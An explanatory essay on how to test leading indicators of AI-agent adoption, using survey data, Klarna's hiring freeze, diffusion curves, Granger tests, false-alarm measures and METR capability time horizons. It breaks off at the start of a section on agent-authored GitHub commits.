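# Which indicators give early warning of the spread of AI agents

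## What is spreading, and what it means for an indicator to lead

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using software tools and taking actions, with limited human input. Where a chatbot explains how to correct a spreadsheet, an agent opens the file, corrects it, checks the totals and emails it to whoever asked. OpenAI released Codex, a well-known agent for programming and office work, in April 2025. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex had more than five times as many weekly users at the start of June 2026 as at the start of January.

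Official figures on firms and jobs take months to appear, and few have a separate category for agents, so there is interest in leading indicators. A leading indicator is a series of figures that regularly moves before a specific quantity, called the target, that someone wants to predict. Building permits are the textbook example, because a builder needs a permit before building a house, so permits fall before construction does. With AI agents, choosing the target takes as much care as choosing the indicator, because "the spread of agents" can refer to quite different quantities.

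### What counts as an agent

Lassiter and Bent (2026) reviewed the research in *Defining AI Agents* and found no accepted definition of an AI agent. The companies that sell agents also disagree. OpenAI defines them as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which emphasises delegation, while Anthropic requires that the language model itself direct its steps and its use of tools. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* reserves "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that divide up a complex goal and work on it over long periods, but most other writers use "agentic" for anything to do with agents.

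The disagreement matters for measurement. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) distinguishes an agent's autonomy (how far it works without follow-up prompts), the complexity of the goals it can pursue, and its action space (the set of actions open to it). Tools determine only the action space, so an outsider who counts tools or tool calls learns little about autonomy, which depends on how someone sets up the system. Johnston and colleagues had the same difficulty inside OpenAI. In one week of June 2026, 60.3% of turns with Codex called at least one external tool, but so did 21.9% of turns with ChatGPT, which they class as conversational. They call tool use an imperfect proxy for agency because some simple conversations involve a tool and some agents rarely use one.

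Most business surveys don't ask about agents. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) sorts firms' AI into large language models, visual content creation, two uses of machine learning, robotics, and everything else. A firm whose agent processes its invoices and a firm where one manager drafts emails with a chatbot would presumably both tick "large language models". Statistics Canada has a single category for "virtual agents or chat bots", although these are the two things that most need separating. A rise in "AI use" in either country could therefore come entirely from chatbots.

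*AI Adoption Research* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, found that 16% of firms used AI and that 7% of those used agentic AI, or about 1% of all firms. But the 7% is based on a few dozen firms among the 645 adopters interviewed, and the interviews ended on 2 May 2025, within weeks of Codex's first, limited release.

### Adoption, intensity and effects on work

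Diffusion, the spread of a technology over time, covers both adoption and intensity of use. Adoption is whether a firm or person uses the technology at all, under a stated definition, and the matching target is the share of firms using agents. Intensity is how much work an adopter gives to the technology. Effects on hiring and employment are a separate target. Adoption and intensity can give opposite impressions of the same moment. Johnston and colleagues found that 17.3% of people with an organisational account had used Codex in the previous 28 days, yet Codex produced 63.3% of the output tokens (the units of text in which AI models read and write) from those accounts. The agent had therefore overtaken the chatbot in tokens even though most account holders had not used it in that period.

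Growth in use also divides between new adopters and heavier use by existing ones. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) covers customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large workplaces. Their total output tokens rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among firms that had already adopted by June 2025, output rose nearly fourfold, so roughly half the growth came from firms whose answer to a yes-or-no question about adoption would not have changed. Most of the output came from ordinary chat, so this split is evidence about AI use in general and only weak evidence about agents. Among US public companies, larger firms are more likely to adopt the product, but larger adopters use it less per employee than smaller ones.

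Employment is further off still. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, draws on a special supplement to the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), in which the Bureau asks firms about AI use every two weeks. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of firms used AI in a business function, but only 2% attributed a decrease in employment to it. How a firm uses AI seems to matter. Firms that used AI in more functions, or had invested more in it, were more likely to report such decreases. The range of tasks for which workers used AI had no significant link with the decreases after the paper controlled for functions and investment. These are correlations at one point in time, so they do not establish whether the AI use or the decreases came first.

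### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish payments firm, launched a customer-service assistant built on OpenAI's models in early 2024. *Klarna froze hiring because of AI* (Hogg, 2024) relayed the firm's figures, which showed the assistant handling two-thirds of customer chats, equivalent to the work of 700 full-time staff. Adoption and heavy use therefore arrived almost together.

Klarna stopped recruiting before it launched the assistant. In a CBS News interview, *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski dated the freeze to October, some months before the launch. EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans* dates it to December 2023, which is still earlier than the assistant. A spokesperson described the policy to Hogg as "Let's not recruit now, let's see how this plays out." Klarna's service agents already had an AI "co-pilot" that sped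 up their work, but the system that resolved customers' problems on its own came after the freeze.

Headcount has fallen more slowly. Klarna had 5,527 employees at the end of 2022, 4,352 at the end of 2023 and 3,422 at the end of 2024, according to figures Banking Dive took from its share filing. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the company had about 3,000 staff and that Siemiatkowski expected fewer than 2,000 by 2030, with the reduction coming entirely from people leaving voluntarily. The expected decline would end more than six years after the freeze.

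The causes are less clear than the dates. Staff numbers fell by 21% in both 2023 and 2024. By Siemiatkowski's account, recruiting went on until the last quarter of 2023, so something besides the hiring freeze was probably already shrinking the company. The spokesperson told Hogg that AI did not directly explain that year's fall. In the later share filing, Klarna told investors that the reduction came from a strategic decision to cut headcount and "drive operational efficiency by leveraging AI". These totals never included the 700 service agents, who worked for outside contractors, so any jobs lost would show up on other companies' payrolls, perhaps in other countries. Klarna later began hiring people for customer service again.

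### Leading in time and publishing early

Economists call a series leading if it regularly moves before the target, coincident if it moves with it, and lagging if it moves afterwards. The label depends on which two series are compared, so hiring may lag the adoption of agents but lead total employment. Hiring leads employment almost by arithmetic. Siemiatkowski puts natural departures at about 20% a year. At that rate, a firm of 3,000 that stops hiring overnight shrinks gradually, to 2,400 after one year and 1,920 after two.

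Lead time is the interval between the indicator's movement and the target's. It is easy to confuse with earlier publication, which is a separate advantage. Every figure has a publication lag, the delay between an event and the release of the figure that records it. Suppose series A moves six months before the target but takes eight months to appear, while series B moves at the same time as the target and appears two weeks later. A reader learns of the target's change from B two weeks after it happens and from A two months after. If the official figure for the target takes a year to appear, both series are available sooner, and B is available first even though it has no lead time.

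A series gives warning of an event before it occurs only if its lead time exceeds its publication lag, and the usable warning is the difference between the two. Someone who wants to retrain workers before vacancies become scarce needs such a series. A coincident series that is published quickly can only show the present, while official statistics still describe last year. Statisticians use these series for nowcasts, which estimate the current value of a quantity before its official figure is published. Such estimates are very useful for a technology whose user numbers can multiply fivefold in five months.

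### The supposed chain

Most proposed indicators are based on the idea that AI agents spread in stages. First, an AI laboratory's models become capable of some kind of task, and the laboratory releases a product that does it. Software developers adopt the product. Firms then pay for it, change their workflows around it, and later alter their hiring. Finally, employment and output shift. If the stages happen in this order, a change at one stage gives warning of changes at later stages, and changes at earlier stages give longer warning.

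Some evidence supports parts of this. Codex began as a command-line tool for programmers, and its growth in 2026 was quickest among people who are not developers. But capability alone does not produce use. Codex accounted for 99.8% of output tokens among OpenAI's workers, 63.3% in outside organisations and 16.5% among individual users. Johnston and colleagues reason that if only capability mattered, use would be similar wherever the same model was available. They attribute the gaps to differences in access to files and systems, skills, management and arrangements for checking the work. They also suggest that use among OpenAI's staff may show what use will look like elsewhere once these obstacles are gone. That may be so, but staff with unlimited free use of their employer's product are an unusual sample for forecasting use in other workplaces, such as an insurance office.

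DSIT found that 71% of adopting firms had considered AI for around a year before deploying it. DSIT asked for the time to the nearest year, and one year is the shortest answer in the published results, so the figure probably includes firms that decided within a few months.

The order as a whole is a hypothesis, and Klarna is a counterexample. Siemiatkowski says employees stay about five years on average, and an employer who expects agents to do a job two years from now has a reason not to fill the vacancy today. The hiring freeze then comes before the workflow changes, and possibly before the firm uses any agent. In that case, falling recruitment measures managers' beliefs about agents, which can be wrong.

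Workers can also adopt AI before their employers do. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* records staff using AI for their tasks in firms that have not formally adopted it, and in Britain the ONS found more employees than businesses reporting use. Work may therefore change before the firm first pays for AI. An outside event can also affect a late stage, such as employment. Klarna cut about 800 jobs in 2022 because, Siemiatkowski said, investor sentiment had changed; the layoffs had nothing to do with AI. An analyst who compared Klarna's staff numbers with its use of AI would see employment appear to respond to the company's AI assistant two years before the assistant existed. There are statistical tests for distinguishing a real lead from such a coincidence.

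### The diffusion curve and its hidden ceiling

Even a correctly ordered chain leaves open how far the spread will go. The standard description of diffusion is the logistic curve, an S-shape in which the share of users rises slowly, then fast, then slowly again:

$$s(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_0)}}$$

Here $s(t)$ is the share that has adopted by time $t$, $K$ is the ceiling at which the share levels off, $r$ sets the speed, and $t_0$ is the date when the share reaches half of $K$ and grows fastest.

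In the classic application, *Hybrid Corn* (1957), Zvi Griliches fitted logistic curves to the percentage of corn acreage that farmers in different parts of the United States had planted with hybrid seed. Iowa went from 10% to 90% in about four years, while Alabama started roughly a decade later. Griliches gave each region its own starting date, speed and ceiling, then tried to explain all three by economics. Starting dates differed in large part because breeders had to develop hybrids suited to each region and seed companies went first to where they expected to sell most. Speeds and ceilings depended largely on how much a farmer stood to gain from switching. The availability of suitable seed therefore led adoption in each region, but it did not determine how many farmers would eventually plant it.

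The ceiling is also the hardest part of the curve to estimate from early data. The curve grows at a rate of $r\,s\,(1 - s/K)$. While $s$ is small compared with $K$, the term in brackets is close to one and $K$ hardly affects growth, so a slightly higher speed makes up for a much lower ceiling. For example, two imaginary technologies could both start at 1% of firms, one with a ceiling of 20% and a speed of 0.500 per quarter, the other with a ceiling of 80% and a speed of 0.446.

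| Quarter | Share of firms, ceiling 20% | Share of firms, ceiling 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| 4 | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| 8 | 14.8% | 24.8% |
| 12 | 19.1% | 58.2% |
| 16 | 19.9% | 75.3% |

Over the first year, the curves differ by at most about 0.14 percentage points. A simple random sample of 3,500 firms, the number DSIT interviewed, has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of about 0.3 points at that level of adoption, so a survey that size could not distinguish the two curves. Two years later, one technology has almost stopped spreading and the other has reached most firms.

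Griliches avoided this difficulty because he wrote after the adoption curve had flattened in much of the country. He tried different ceilings until the transformed data fell on a straight line. About 1% of British firms used agents in early 2025, so nobody could have chosen a ceiling from the data then.

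## How to test whether one series leads another

A test of a claimed lead starts with choosing a target, such as the share of US firms using agents, and a horizon, such as four quarters ahead. The analyst should write both down before looking at the data, because almost any series will appear to lead something at some horizon. The horizon also affects which indicator works best. Berge and Jordà (2013), in *A chronology of turning points in economic activity*, dated Spain's recessions since 1850 and found that a variable can separate recessions from expansions well at short range and badly at long range, or the reverse. They recommend choosing predictors separately for each horizon.

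### Granger's test

The economist Clive Granger proposed the standard test in 1969. It compares two predictions of the target, one from the target's own past and one that adds the indicator's past. Econlib's *Clive W. J. Granger* gives the reason for starting with the target's own past: this quarter's GDP is partly predictable from earlier GDP, so a second series deserves credit only for what it adds. For a horizon of $h$ quarters and two lags of each series, the regression is

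$$y_{t+h} - y_t = \alpha + \beta_1 \Delta y_t + \beta_2 \Delta y_{t-1} + \gamma_1 \Delta x_t + \gamma_2 \Delta x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_{t+h}$$

Here $y_t$ is the target in quarter $t$, $x_t$ is the indicator, $\Delta$ means the change since the previous quarter, and $\varepsilon$ is what the equation doesn't explain. The $\beta$ terms capture the target's own momentum. If the two $\gamma$ terms are jointly further from zero than chance would plausibly explain, economists say the indicator "Granger-causes" the target. When $h$ is more than one quarter, successive outcomes overlap (the change from quarter 1 to quarter 5 shares three quarters with the change from 2 to 6), so the analyst needs standard errors that allow for the overlap.

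Granger causality means only that one series comes before another and helps to predict it, not that it causes it. In a sample of firms that, like Klarna, stopped hiring before they launched an AI assistant, falls in recruitment would Granger-cause AI use, even if managers' expectations of AI had caused the falls. A forecaster can use such a lead for as long as managers keep behaving this way, but subsidising recruitment would not stop agents from spreading.

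Agents also have very little history. A quarterly series that starts with Codex's release in April 2025 has seven values by the end of 2026, which give six changes. The lags use up the first two, leaving four rows to estimate five coefficients, too few to run even this small equation on a single national series. Weekly figures would supply more rows but not much more information, because each new value of a smooth series nearly repeats the one before, as Granger and Newbold (1974) pointed out in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*.

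### Beating a simple forecast

An equation can fit the past well and still forecast badly, so the next step is to test it on data not used to estimate it. The analyst estimates the equation on, say, the first eight quarters, forecasts quarter 12, records the error, then adds a quarter and repeats. The analyst does the same with a simple forecast that ignores the indicator, and usually compares the two by their root mean squared errors (the square root of the average squared error, which gives large misses more weight).

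The choice of simple forecast matters a great deal. Many economists use "no change", which Granger and Newbold considered adequate for many economic series because those series move little from one period to the next. That forecast is far too easy to beat when a technology is spreading fast. The imaginary technology with an 80% ceiling in the diffusion table above goes from 1.0% of firms to 5.6% in its first year and 24.8% in its second. At the end of the first year, a "no change" forecast for the second is 19 points too low. Assuming that the first year's growth rate will repeat gives a forecast of about 31%, which is between six and seven points too high. An indicator whose forecast missed by ten points would easily beat "no change" but do worse than the forecast based on repeated growth.

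The same trend forecast does much worse for the technology with a 20% ceiling. Adoption reaches only 14.8% by then, and the forecast misses by almost 17 points. The two technologies are nearly indistinguishable during the first year, so an indicator would be most useful if it showed early where the curve was going to bend. A series that merely rises when adoption is rising adds little to the trend forecast.

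The last step is to repeat the exercise using data vintages, the versions of each series that forecasters had at the time. Today's file contains revised figures that nobody had then, and it doesn't show how late the figures were published. If adoption figures take two quarters to appear, a forecaster at the end of quarter 8 knows adoption only up to quarter 6, so a forecast for quarter 12 spans six quarters rather than four. Definitions can also introduce later knowledge. A list of agent-related keywords drawn up in 2026 will include product names that nobody knew to look for in 2024. If a researcher applies that list to job advertisements from 2024, the resulting series will seem to predict better than any index available then.

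*Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* (Edison, 2000) shows how much results can depend on the data used. Edison repeated a study of currency crises using figures collected from the same International Monetary Fund database nearly two years later. In the original study, 13 of 14 indicators gave at least one warning before half or more of the crises. In the repeat, only seven did. Data revisions were one likely reason, though Edison also had trouble reconstructing two of the indicators and did not know how the original study had treated missing data. Composite business-cycle indices have also performed worse in real time than in hindsight.

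### Trends that look like leads

In 1926 the British statistician Udny Yule asked why unrelated series so often correlate over time. Statpics' *Nonsense! Correlations!* (2014) reproduces his example, which compared England's death rate with a series on marriages from 1866 to 1911. Both fell, and their correlation was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Any two series with steady trends will correlate strongly.

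Two unrelated series can appear related even if neither has a steady trend. Granger and Newbold used a computer to generate random walks, series in which each value equals the previous one plus a random step. They paired each walk of 50 values with an unrelated one and applied the standard significance test, which should give a false positive about 5% of the time. It gave one 76% of the time, and 96% of the time with five unrelated walks as explanatory series. When they used the changes in the walks instead of the levels, the error rate for a single explanatory series fell to 8%. They also reported a regression of British consumption on the money stock and other spending between 1947 and 1962, which accounted for 99% of the variation in levels but none of the variation in changes.

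Xie and Zhu (2026) proved in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks* that the problem remains with longer series and with rank correlations, which use only the order of the values. As the walks get longer, the typical distance of Spearman's rank correlation from zero approaches about 0.47. The conventional test's threshold for significance, however, keeps falling as data accumulate. At 2,000 observations, the test treats any correlation further than 0.044 from zero as significant. With enough data, it will find a relationship between almost any two independent random walks.

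Adoption curves are an even harder case because they share a shape. Suppose air fryers spread through households and agents spread through firms along two unrelated logistic curves. The air-fryer curve has a ceiling of 60% and a speed of 0.5 per quarter, and reaches its midpoint in quarter 8. The agent curve has a ceiling of 40% and a speed of 0.6 per quarter, and reaches its midpoint a year later.

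| Quarter | Households with an air fryer | Firms using agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 7.2% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 30.0% | 3.3% |
| 12 | 52.8% | 20.0% |
| 16 | 58.9% | 36.7% |
| 20 | 59.9% | 39.7% |

Over the 21 quarters, the agent and air fryer shares have a correlation of 0.91 in the same quarter. If the analyst compares each quarter's agent share with the air fryer share from four quarters earlier, the correlation rises to 0.999, and air fryers appear to lead agents by a year.

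Taking changes worked well for random walks but hardly helps here. The quarterly changes in each curve form a hump, the two humps are a year apart, and at that lag the changes correlate at 0.995. Granger's regression could easily give a false positive too. Its terms for the target's own past cannot predict the bend in the agent curve, but the air-fryer curve has already bent, so adding the air-fryer data would seem to improve the forecast. Each series rises and levels off only once in the 21 quarters, so the data contain a single coincidence of timing.

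### Repairing the test

Granger and Newbold recommended using changes rather than levels for most smooth economic series, but warned that no rule suits every case. They suggested building the model both ways and interpreting the results together. A model that uses only changes can miss a long-run link between two series. Some pairs wander but tend to move back toward each other after drifting apart, as federal revenue and spending appear to do in Econlib's example. Economists call such series cointegrated, and the gap between them helps to predict what happens next.

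Comparison across sectors deals with the air fryers. Let $i$ stand for a sector, and add two sets of constants to the regression:

$$y_{i,t+h} - y_{i,t} = a_i + c_t + \beta\,\Delta y_{i,t} + \gamma\,\Delta x_{i,t} + \varepsilon_{i,t+h}$$

The term $a_i$ absorbs whatever makes one sector grow faster than another throughout the period, and $c_t$ absorbs whatever affects every sector alike in a given quarter. Air-fryer ownership is the same for insurers and builders, so $c_t$ removes it. A series on job advertisements could pass the test, but only if advertisements rose in insurance before they rose in construction and agents then spread through insurance first.

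Sectors that differ in one respect usually differ in others. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, compared 19 US sectors by the share of firms that used AI in 2017. That share has a correlation of 0.89 with the share using AI in 2025–26, as measured by BTOS, so it was a good guide to how the sectors would rank eight years later. But the 2017 share has a correlation of 0.92 with the use of cloud computing and 0.90 with the use of specialised software, so it may only have identified the sectors that buy new software early. It also did not show when AI use would start to grow quickly.

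Gan then checked whether 2017 AI use came before job losses in occupations that mostly produce work rather than judge it. Between 2022 and 2025, these occupations grew more slowly in sectors with more AI, by about half a percentage point a year for a typical increase in each measure. As a placebo test, Gan ran the same regression on 2016–2019, when generative AI could have had no effect. The estimated slowdown was slightly larger, although too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The slower growth after 2022 therefore probably has a cause that predates generative AI.

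The study also shows why a hypothesis should come before the results. Gan's planned main measure, the share of employment in AI-using firms, showed almost nothing in any period. Gan switched to the share of firms using AI because it predicted later AI use better, and discloses that the employment results for both measures were already known by then. Of eight estimates (two measures over four periods), one was significant. If the eight were independent, chance alone would produce at least one such result about a third of the time.

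Testing more series or more lead times makes this much worse. Someone who tests 100 useless series at the 5% level should expect about five to come out significant, and has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one. Trying four lead times for each series raises the expected number to 20. These figures hold only if the test is sound. If the useless series were random walks and the analyst used levels, Granger and Newbold's error rate implies about 76 false positives out of 100.

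An analyst who must search through many series can demand stronger evidence. Testing 100 series at a significance level of 0.05%, for instance, keeps the chance of any false discovery below about 5%. It is safer to choose a series using one group of firms and test it on another. The second group needs to be different in kind, because a pattern can depend on a few unusual firms. Chatterji and colleagues found that US public companies with more accumulated spending per employee on administration and sales, on research, or on software were more likely to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise. When they left out technology firms and others with heavy research spending, only the link with research remained significant. The link with administration and sales halved. The link with software fell only from 0.008 to 0.006, and lost significance mostly because the smaller sample made it harder to measure.

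### Yes-or-no warnings

Sometimes the target is an event, such as a sector's AI use starting to climb quickly, and the indicator either gives a warning or does not. Economists who study currency crises developed the standard tools. In *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998) monitored a set of monthly series. When a series crossed its threshold, they counted it as a signal that a crisis might follow within 24 months. They set each threshold at the same percentile for all countries, so a fall in exports had to be extreme by a country's own standards to count as a signal.

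The method sorts every period into one of four cells. In the following hypothetical example, 10 of 40 sector-quarters (one sector in one quarter) came before rapid adoption of agents.

| | Rapid adoption followed | It did not follow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| No signal | 2 | 24 | 26 |
| Total | 10 | 30 | 40 |

The hit rate is the share of events that had a warning, 8 out of 10, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of uneventful quarters with a warning, 6 out of 30, or 20%. The noise-to-signal ratio is the false-alarm rate divided by the hit rate, or 0.25. A series that signalled at random would score about 1. Kaminsky and colleagues chose the threshold that minimized this ratio.

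A manager who has just received a warning wants to know the chance that rapid adoption will follow. This chance, called the precision, is 8 out of 14, or 57%. So 43% of the warnings are wrong, even though the false-alarm rate is 20%. The first percentage is a share of all warnings and the second is a share of the cases without rapid adoption, but people often confuse them. The indicator is right in 32 of the 40 cases, or 80%, while a forecaster who never gives a warning would be right in 75%.

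Precision depends heavily on how common the event is. If $\pi$ is the share of periods that come before an event and $N$ is the noise-to-signal ratio,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{1 + N\,(1-\pi)/\pi}$$

With $N = 0.25$ and $\pi = 25\%$, this gives the 57% above. In a calmer period, when rapid adoption follows only 5% of sector-quarters, an indicator with the same hit and false-alarm rates has a precision of 17%, so about five warnings in six are wrong.

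Real crises show the same effect. *Early Warning System* (Goldstein, Kaminsky and Reinhart, 2000) applied the method to 87 currency crises and 29 banking crises. The real exchange rate, a currency's value adjusted for prices, was the best monthly indicator for both. Before currency crises, its noise-to-signal ratio was 0.22 and its precision was 62%. Before banking crises, the ratio was still fairly good at 0.35, but precision was only 24%, largely because banking crises were much rarer.

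Their tables also include the share of crises preceded by at least one signal, a measure that makes the indicators look better. The gap between domestic and foreign interest rates gave at least one signal before every banking crisis for which there were data, yet only 16% of its signals came before a crisis. An indicator that signals often will miss few crises, because one lucky signal in the 24 months before a crisis is enough to count.

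Minimising the noise-to-signal ratio has the opposite fault, because it favours series that rarely signal. In the imaginary case, a stricter threshold might give three correct warnings and no false ones. The ratio would be zero and the precision 100%, but the indicator would miss seven of the ten events. In Edison's enlarged sample of 28 countries, the real exchange rate had the best ratio of all the indicators but ranked only 15th by the share of crises it predicted.

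A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots an indicator's hit rate against its false-alarm rate at every possible threshold, so the tester doesn't have to commit to one. The area under the curve is the chance that the indicator is higher in a randomly chosen quarter before an event than in a randomly chosen quarter without one. A useless indicator scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. In Berge and Jordà's Spanish data, employment scored 0.96 at telling recessions from expansions in the same month. But employment was one of the five series they had used to date the recessions, so that score is partly circular. A study of agents would have the same flaw if it used an indicator to define the "rapid adoption" that the indicator was supposed to predict.

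Someone has to choose the threshold for a warning, and the obvious one may not be the best. Econbrowser's *Receiver operating characteristics curve* describes an earlier version of the method, in which Berge and Jordà examined a survey of US purchasing managers. A reading of 50 means as many managers report improvement as deterioration, but the best cut-off for declaring a recession was 44.7. The choice also depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed event.

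The ROC curve has a limitation too, because neither of its axes accounts for how rare the event is. Lahiri and Yang measured how much the ROC curve could exaggerate the value of the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates as a predictor of recessions. They instead used a curve of precision against the hit rate, which is more informative when events are rare.

The 40 sector-quarters are also a small sample. With 8 hits in 10 events, a 95% confidence interval for the true hit rate runs from about 44% to 97%, and that assumes the ten events are independent. If they came from three sectors in the same two quarters, the evidence would be much weaker.

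### One wave of agents

Goldstein and colleagues studied crises in 25 countries over more than two decades. The ranking of their indicators hardly changed when they extended an earlier sample from 20 countries to 25, which suggested that it would hold in other countries too. AI agents have spread only once so far, so national figures contain one take-off, and any series that happened to rise in 2024 will appear to have predicted it. The evidence therefore has to come from many firms, sectors and countries within the same wave.

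Adding more sectors or firms does not by itself make up for this, because they are not independent. When OpenAI or Anthropic releases a better agent, it reaches insurers and builders on the same day. If the shocks to $n$ sectors have a pairwise correlation of $\rho$, an average over those sectors is only as reliable as an average over $n/(1 + (n-1)\rho)$ independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, 19 sectors are equivalent to about three independent ones, and a thousand firms to only about 3.3.

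Comparisons between sectors also tend to give a ranking, but people who want early warning need dates. Edison noted that studies comparing countries at a single point in time could show which weaknesses the countries hit by a crisis had in common, but did not help predict the next crisis. Gan's 2017 figures have the same limitation, since they rank sectors by AI use and give no date for its growth.

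Comparing sectors can help measure an indicator's lead time when agents start spreading in those sectors at different dates. Griliches had this advantage with hybrid corn, which began spreading rapidly in Iowa roughly a decade before it did in Alabama. Suppose an indicator began rising two to three quarters before agents spread in software firms, then did the same in finance and later in law. Each sector would provide a separate measurement of the lead time. An analyst could estimate the lead from the early sectors, publish forecasts for the late ones, and check them against later adoption. Accurate forecasts would be much stronger evidence than a close fit to all the sectors at once, especially if the late sectors were very different from software, as construction is.

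The sector results apply to the whole economy only if a rise in the indicator means the same thing when it happens in every sector at once as when it happens in one. The test can't check this, because the term $c_t$ removed everything that happened to all sectors together. That excluded unrelated trends such as the one in air fryers, but also price cuts, new models and changes in the law, which may be the main reasons why national adoption speeds up or stalls. The assumption is plausible for signed contracts to install agents, which commit a firm to spending money whatever its sector. It is less plausible for mentions of agents in company reports, because a fashion can raise them in every sector without any change in use.

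For a target such as the share of firms using agents, the national forecast is simply the average of the sector forecasts, weighted by the number of firms in each. Employment is more difficult because firms compete. Suppose two firms have 100 staff each, and one adopts agents, wins customers from the other and grows to 110 while its rival shrinks to 90. Comparing the two firms would link adoption to 20 more jobs, even though total employment has not changed.

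## Capability tests and public traces of agents

Capability is supposedly the first step in the chain from AI laboratory to labour market, so results on tests of what agents can do should change before any other indicator. Agents already in use also leave public traces, such as labelled changes to computer code, which anyone can count without waiting for a survey.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known capability series comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It tracks the 50% time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*.

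METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI agent then makes six attempts at every task. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success, $p$, to the human time, $t$:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b\log_2 t)}}$$

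The constant $b$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and the 50% horizon is $2^{a/b}$, the length at which the exponent is zero. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success can vary widely among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

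Horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Between 2019 and early 2025, they doubled about every seven months. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. METR had warned that its older tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours. On those tasks, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

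The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons rose by 28–47% once the analysis took account of people's failed attempts. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and concluded that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Forecasters therefore can't assume that each doubling will add the same amount to adoption.

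### From capability to use

Ordinary work is messier than METR's tasks, which come with complete instructions and automatic scoring. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents at OpenAI completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. That suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, perhaps a tenth of METR's highest figure, although the tasks and probably the models differ. Results varied a lot by type of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of checks on training runs but failing at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference (running finished models).

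The research institute Epoch AI tested six models on its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its capabilities index. METR also set tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, though newer models came closer to the required standard than those of a year before.

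There is little evidence that use follows capability after a predictable delay. Coding agents began spreading quickly in public software projects around March 2025, when the horizon was about an hour. But this is one coincidence of timing, and both series have risen ever since, as air fryers and agents did in the earlier example. Use also differs among people with access to the same models, as the gaps in Codex use showed. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that use of coding agents was growing faster among the company's researchers than among its other teams.

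A simple calculation shows why the delay could vary by sector. Suppose a task takes a person $H$ hours. Running an agent costs the equivalent of $c$ hours and checking its work takes $k$ hours. A person has to redo every failed task, and a share $m$ of failures slips past the check and does further damage worth $L$ hours. With success rate $p$, the agent saves

$$S = pH - c - k - (1-p)\,mL$$

and breaks even when

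$$p^* = \frac{c + k + mL}{H + mL}$$

The following figures are invented for two eight-hour tasks.

| | Software repair | Insurance claim |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running the agent | 0.5 hours | 0.5 hours |
| Checking | 0.5 hours | 2 hours |
| Share of failures missed | 5% | 10% |
| Damage from a missed failure | 10 hours | 100 hours |
| Success rate needed to break even | 18% | 69% |

An agent that succeeds half the time would save the software firm 2.75 hours per task but lose the insurer 3.5 hours, so only the software firm would have a reason to buy it. Most of the insurer's difficulty comes from liability, the damage term. Integration, the work of connecting an agent to a firm's files and systems, is a separate one-off effort that a firm recoups only over many tasks.

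Price also affects adoption. Udinmwen reported that some AI researchers had coding-agent bills of up to $23,000 a day. If the price of agents halved, firms could adopt them with no change in the time horizon, and a forecast based on capability alone would miss that adoption.

METR's figures are timely, although it skips some models. Testing a model typically takes at least one or two weeks, so a time horizon published in November could give months of warning about a sector if someone had estimated the delay before agents spread there.

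### Code that agents write in public

GitHub is a website where programmers store and share code. They save each set of changes as a "commit" and often propose changes through a "pull request", which others review. Many coding agents add their names to commits and pull requests. These agents also read instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which programmers keep alongside the code.

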